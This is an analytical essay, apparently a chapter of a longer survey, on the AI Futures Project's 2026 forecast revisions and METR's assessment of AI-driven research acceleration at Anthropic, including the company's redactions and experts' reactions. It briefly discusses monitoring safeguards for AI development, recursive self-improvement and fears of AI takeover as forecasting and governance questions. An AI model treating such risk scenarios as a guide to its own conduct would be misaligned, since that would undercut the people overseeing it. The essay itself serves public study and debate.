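Soon after explaining why its dates had moved later, the AI Futures Project began moving them earlier again. In April 2026 Kokotajlo moved his median for the automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030. By November the team expected a more demanding milestone, the superhuman AI researcher, in 2027. The table includes Brendan Halstead, another forecaster, who first published his own dates in August.

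| Date of forecast | Milestone | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median | Halstead's median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | Automated coder | Late 2029 | Early 2032 | |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 | |
| August 2026 | Automated coder | November 2027 | January 2030 | January 2029 |
| August 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | About the end of 2028 | About 2030 | |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | 2027 | 2027 | 2027 |

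The November medians ran from May to November 2027, on the condition that nobody deliberately slows AI development by much.

The growth of METR's time horizons explains at least part of the April change. In January Kokotajlo had expected it to slow towards the older pace of about one doubling every seven months. The team's April update put the current pace at one doubling every 4 to 4.5 months. If automating coding takes ten more doublings, it is about three and a half years away at the faster pace and almost six at the slower one.

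### Two new ways to date the automated coder

The April forecasts still depended on a guess about how long a time horizon an automated coder needs. In August Lifland and colleagues added two other starting points, coding uplift and revenue, and gave uplift the most weight.

Coding uplift is how many times faster AI makes software engineers at leading companies. An uplift of 1 means AI gives no help, so AI's contribution is the uplift minus 1. The method assumes that this contribution grows exponentially. The 2025 code had instead let the whole multiplier grow exponentially, which was the bug titotal's critique exposed. A forecaster needs three estimates: the uplift today, the time uplift minus 1 takes to double, and the uplift an automated coder would provide.

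Kokotajlo's estimates were 2, five months and 20. AI's contribution therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes log2(19), or about 4.2 doublings. At five months each, that is 21 months, and counting from mid-August 2026 gives May 2028. Changing one estimate at a time gives these dates:

| Change to Kokotajlo's estimates | Doublings needed | Automated coder arrives |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.2 | May 2028 |
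| Required uplift of 32 | 5.0 | September 2028 |
| Uplift today of 4 | 2.7 | September 2027 |
| Uplift today of 1.2 | 6.6 | May 2029 |
| Uplift today of 1.04 | 8.9 | Spring 2030 |
| Doubling time of 3.5 months | 4.2 | November 2027 |

The required level matters much less here than it did with time horizons. Raising it from 20 to 32, the median in the team's full model, adds under four months. Raising the required horizon from one month to 100 years adds about ten doublings, which take more than three years even at four months each.

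Today's uplift matters more, but it is hard to measure. Kokotajlo treated 1.04 as roughly the lowest plausible value because a METR study had found 1.04 to 1.2. METR thought its figures were too low, since programmers who find AI most useful were less willing to take part. Anthropic's staff estimated it at 4 on average in an April 2026 survey. Ryan Greenblatt privately estimated 1.7 for AI research overall, and the figure for coding alone would presumably be higher.

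The doubling time came from the same staff surveys. The survey figure rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, so AI's contribution grew twelvefold, from 0.25 to 3, and doubled about every two months. The second survey covered Mythos Preview, a model well above Anthropic's usual trend, and correcting for that gives a doubling time of 3.5 months. Kokotajlo settled on five months because he partly deferred to Lifland and Greenblatt, who thought the growth was slower.

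He accepted that employees probably overstate how much AI helps them, but argued that this wouldn't affect the doubling time unless the overstatement was growing. He's right if people exaggerate AI's contribution by the same proportion every time. But a striking new model could make staff more enthusiastic as well as more productive, and then the surveys would show faster growth than there was. METR's earlier study, in which programmers thought AI had sped them up although it had slowed them down, is a reason to worry about this.

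The revenue method relates the leading AI company's income to its models' score on Epoch AI's capability index. So far, each 15-point gain on the index had come with a tenfold rise in revenue. The forecaster then guesses how much a company would earn once it had an automated coder. In an invented example, the leader earns $60 billion a year and would earn $1 trillion with an automated coder. It would reach $1 trillion in about 19 months if revenue grew sixfold a year, which is within the range the forecasters used, or in about 15 months if revenue grew tenfold. Kokotajlo's January check had only extrapolated revenue over time. Tying revenue to capability lets the forecast respond if AI progress speeds up or datacentre building slows down, though prices and the share of chips serving customers also affect revenue.

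Kokotajlo was struck that time horizons, uplift and revenue gave him nearly the same date for the automated coder. As a fourth check, he estimated that it would arrive in mid-2027 if events moved at 75% of the speed in AI 2027, and in early 2028 if they moved at 60%. The agreement made him slightly more confident. I would give it less weight if the same person had chosen all the inputs after seeing the results. The team conceded that it might have been unconsciously biased, though it had tried not to look at the results first. Lifland did look at the simple uplift result before he chose his own uplift estimates.

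 The agreement is therefore weaker evidence than three separate forecasts would be.

The August update also based every date on the assumption that AI would advance as fast as is technically feasible. The team's earlier documents had implied that the forecasts allowed for governments or companies slowing things down, but some of the forecasters had assumed no slowdown. The team also began to count the time needed to train a new model before a better algorithm is useful, which made very fast takeoffs less likely in its forecasts.

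All three gave wide 80% ranges for the automated coder. Kokotajlo's ran from January 2027 to April 2030, Halstead's from January 2027 to January 2050, and Lifland's from June 2027 to October 2070. Lifland's median was again later than his model's, for the same reasons as in January. Halstead thought the model's 70% chance of an automated coder by January 2030 was overconfident and cut it to 60%.

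### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

Less than three months later, the team changed its forecasts again, mostly because of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The assessment, published on 5 November, was an attempt to measure whether AI was already speeding up Anthropic's research.

Anthropic had committed to stronger safeguards once AI sped up its research enough to fit two years of progress into one. Rodriguez explains in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that these include making its models harder to steal and monitoring its own AI development. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI.) In August the company said its models hadn't sped up its research that much, and invited METR to examine the claim. Four METR researchers worked on it from 12 August to 29 October. They saw test scores, surveys, and data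 on computing power and staffing, and interviewed about 15 employees, but didn't have unrestricted access to Anthropic's systems or its unreleased models.

Their main measure was Anthropic's version of Epoch's index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. They compared how fast the score rose before and after October 2025. The rate went from about 15 points a year to about 29, according to 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口：超级AI研究员可能明年就来* (2026) ("Former OpenAI researcher changes his mind: a super AI researcher may arrive next year"). METR put the ratio of the new rate to the old at 1.9, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

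The result depends partly on models the public has never used. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three, which finished training between July and October. Anthropic's own estimate, published with its Haiku 5.5 model, was 1.7, and METR's figure is higher because it includes these newer models. Mowshowitz points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone looking only at public models could see a single jump at Mythos and otherwise no change of pace. That reading is much harder to defend when the internal models are included.

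*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR handles the benchmarks, and drops to 1.4 when the calculation includes other companies' models. METR's own range was 1.3 to 3. METR also warned that the index covers tasks that are easy to check, which may exaggerate real improvement, and that progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow. Further automation could instead make the figure too low.

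#### How much of it is AI?

METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the extra speed by October 2026, and for a smaller share in late 2025. It was confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the explanation. New staff, new data or a research breakthrough might have started the acceleration, but METR didn't think they could explain why it lasted so long.

That 80% is a judgement, not a measurement. Some of the most striking evidence for it comes from informal polls on the company's Slack, in which employees said that the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) ("Anthropic hasn't put the brakes on AI"), METR considered these answers very weak evidence, because people put little effort into them and speeding up individual employees doesn't speed up the whole company by as much.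 Staff also told METR that they mostly used AI as an assistant, and that it rarely did research entirely on its own.

METR saw no sign of an obstacle in algorithms, computing power or data that would stop progress over the next 12 months. But it said it wasn't confident in this conclusion and that its understanding of these obstacles had changed several times during the work. This is a serious qualification because a forecast of an intelligence explosion depends on there being no such obstacle.

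#### What Anthropic removed

Anthropic had the right to redact anything that wasn't already public, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The redactions cover much of the reasoning behind the 80% and the analysis of possible obstacles. METR could say when its conclusions depended on redacted material, and it published a table of the important evidence that it could and couldn't discuss. It also said that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its researchers and Anthropic's were unsure how to combine it.

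Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the decision in a statement that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) prints in full. He agreed with many of METR's conclusions and admitted that the redactions make the work harder to check. But he argued that explaining exactly what drives the speed-up would give other companies "a roadmap" for going faster, which would increase the risks METR worries about. It would also reveal commercial secrets, and Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public. Both reasons may be sincere, but outsiders can't tell which one explains any particular deletion. McCandlish promised a report with Anthropic's own analysis in the following weeks.

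The same day, METR also published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed with Anthropic that the models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes METR's judgement that the public version of Anthropic's risk report "overall understates" the acceleration. METR takes no payment from AI companies, but they give it access and free use of their models.

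### "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All"

Five days later, on 10 November, the team published its new forecast under that subtitle. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) said in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that they had hurried because the subject was urgent. They thought that the modelling might contain errors but that these were very unlikely to undermine the main conclusions.

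They first calculated how much of the acceleration came from AI. If progress is 1.9 times as fast as before and AI accounts for 80% of the extra 0.9, AI alone makes progress about 1.7 times as fast (1 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 1.72). The same calculation with METR's wider range of 1.3 to 3 gives 1.24 to 2.6.

Making overall progress 1.7 times as fast requires staff to become much more than 1.7 times as productive. Based on the relationship between talent and algorithmic progress in the team's 2025 post about China, they would have to be about 6.5 times as productive. The employees' claim of 12 times would be more than enough, if it were reliable.

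The figure surprised the team's own model. In August even Kokotajlo's version, the most aggressive, had given less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress this much by November. The team therefore tried several other methods for dating the superhuman AI researcher:

| Method | Date for the superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Continue the recent growth in AI's research taste, with no further acceleration | July or September 2027 |
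| Continue the growth in employees' reported productivity | Mid-2028 |
| Continue the trend in how much of Anthropic's research AI does | Late 2027 |
| Continue the rise in software speed-up per point on Epoch's index | July or December 2027 |
| Tom Davidson's simple model, if software alone can drive an explosion | Some time in 2027 |
| AI Futures Model, using only runs that match a speed-up of 1.7 in November 2026 | February 2027 |

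The fourth row has two dates because the result depends on whether AI was already helping much a year earlier. The method gives December if the employees' reports are accurate, and July if AI gave no meaningful help until the past 12 months.

For the last row, the team ran its old model many times with different inputs and kept only the runs in which AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7 in November 2026. In a typical remaining run, AI already chooses experiments about as well as an average human researcher, so it has little left to learn. When the team also required a speed-up of only 1.2 in May 2026, the dates moved later, because the remaining runs had slower growth than usual.

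Filtering treats METR's number as exact. Suppose the model was right to give a speed-up this large a 4% chance, and that METR would report one 80% of the time if it were real and 10% of the time if it weren't. The chance that it is real would be 25% (0.032 / 0.128). The 4% may have been much too low, since it came from a model that had needed several corrections, and the team had other evidence of fast progress. But the example shows why a sceptic could read the same report and change their forecast much less.

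Several of the six methods also use Anthropic's measurements or its employees' reports, so an error there would affect more than one row. The team tried to work out why its model had been wrong but reached no firm conclusion.

#### Is reality five months ahead of the story?

In November, Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI's contribution to progress was five months ahead of AI 2027. In August the team had said that reality was moving at 70% to 90% of the scenario's speed, but that figure averages many predictions, while the November one concerns a single quantity.

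The five-month figure also depends on how one converts the overall speed-up into a rate of algorithmic progress. A speed-up of 1.7 means that algorithms improve about 2.4 times as fast. OpenBrain would reach that pace in about August 2026 if its multiplier grew smoothly between the dates given in the story, which would put Anthropic slightly behind schedule. The team evidently made the conversion differently. Either way, this part of the story is much closer to happening on time than most people, including some of its authors, expected in 2025.

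The authors' estimates of the chance that AI would be able to beat top experts at virtually every task before 2028 ranged from 35% to 65%. They wanted an industry-wide pause, followed by an international agreement like the one set out in *AI 2040*. They argued that companies weren't on track to align a superhuman AI researcher, and that China could probably steal the method for training one and perhaps the model itself. Kokotajlo wrote that he was "scared, sad, and angry".

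### Reactions to the new date

Mowshowitz thought the forecasters had moved in the right direction but too far. In a later post, he put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 below 50%, though "not so far under 50%". If nobody slowed AI down, he would be surprised, but not shocked, to see nothing close to one by the end of 2028. He worried that people were starting to treat superintelligence in 2027 as the expected outcome instead of a serious possibility.

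Mowshowitz was also unimpressed that METR's report had shocked people so much. Anthropic and OpenAI had been describing the acceleration for months, and he had already adjusted his views. Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up research by only 1.15 to 1.3 times during 2026, which is close to the bottom of METR's range. Mowshowitz's complaint is partly fair, but the companies' statements were weaker evidence, since a company about to sell shares benefits from seeming to be ahead. An outside group with access to internal data could reasonably change more minds.

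Mowshowitz advised making plans that would be ready in time if the crucial events came in 2027 and would still work if they came later. In 2025, titotal had similarly advised choosing plans that survive uncertainty, although the two disagree about how likely the earlier timing is.

Ajeya Cotra of METR, who wasn't describing her own investigation, read the report as evidence that Anthropic had already crossed its threshold of "dramatic acceleration". She also said that some of the evidence, taken naively, would imply extreme superintelligence within a year. But she agreed with critics that the public could examine very little. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes her saying that the debate needs "a far greater quantity and quality of concrete evidence". A sceptic of the intelligence explosion said that the report "is missing too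 much".

The same article describes critics who doubt that METR can act as a check on a company whose cooperation it needs. METR did contradict Anthropic's risk report, which suggests that it doesn't simply repeat what it hears. The harder problem is that outsiders can't test the 80% figure, so readers have to trust either METR's judgement or their own prior opinion.

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher on OpenAI's board, went further than the team. Speaking for himself, he saw a reasonable chance that a disaster within six months would kill very large numbers of people or overthrow the government. Mother Jones called this an outlier even among people who fear AI takeover, most of whom expect the worst dangers to be a few years away. It also noted that these people form a small circle, and that Cotra and Christiano are married. When several members of such a circle change their minds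 after reading the same report, their agreement is weaker evidence than if they had reached their views independently.

The strongest evidence against the 2027 date comes from the companies' records of everyday work, which show AI completing much shorter tasks than benchmarks suggest. Naam says in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that he used little or no Anthropic data because the company hadn't released anything as detailed as OpenAI's. METR's estimate comes almost entirely from Anthropic. So Naam could be right about how AI performs at OpenAI and Google while METR is right about benchmark progress at Anthropic. If Anthropic published its success rates on real research tasks, people could see whether a doubling in benchmark growth brings a similar gain in ordinary work.

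### Alexander's 25%

Alexander has been more cautious than his co-authors. In his 2026 post *My AI Opinions*, he gave a 25% chance of AGI by 2027, on his own definition of the term. According to Astral Codex Ten in April 2025, he expected automation to go more slowly than in the scenario. At the time, he gave the scenario's pace a 20% chance. The 2026 figure is slightly higher, but it is about when AGI arrives, while the earlier one was about the speed of the whole scenario.

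His co-authors' most comparable estimates are 35% to 65% for AI that beats top experts at virtually everything before 2028. Even the lowest is ten points above his. Different definitions may explain some of the gap, and so may timing, because an estimate made before 5 November couldn't have taken METR's report into account.

The team's forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows down, which could explain much of the remaining difference between Alexander and his co-authors. By November a slowdown was a real possibility. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had called for one in September with the support of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, while President Trump and Nvidia's Jensen Huang opposed it. Someone might give AGI a 40% chance by the end of 2027 if development continues at full speed, and a one in three chance that a slowdown rules it out. Their overall estimate would be about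 27%, close to Alexander's, even though they agree with the more cautious of his co-authors about the technology.
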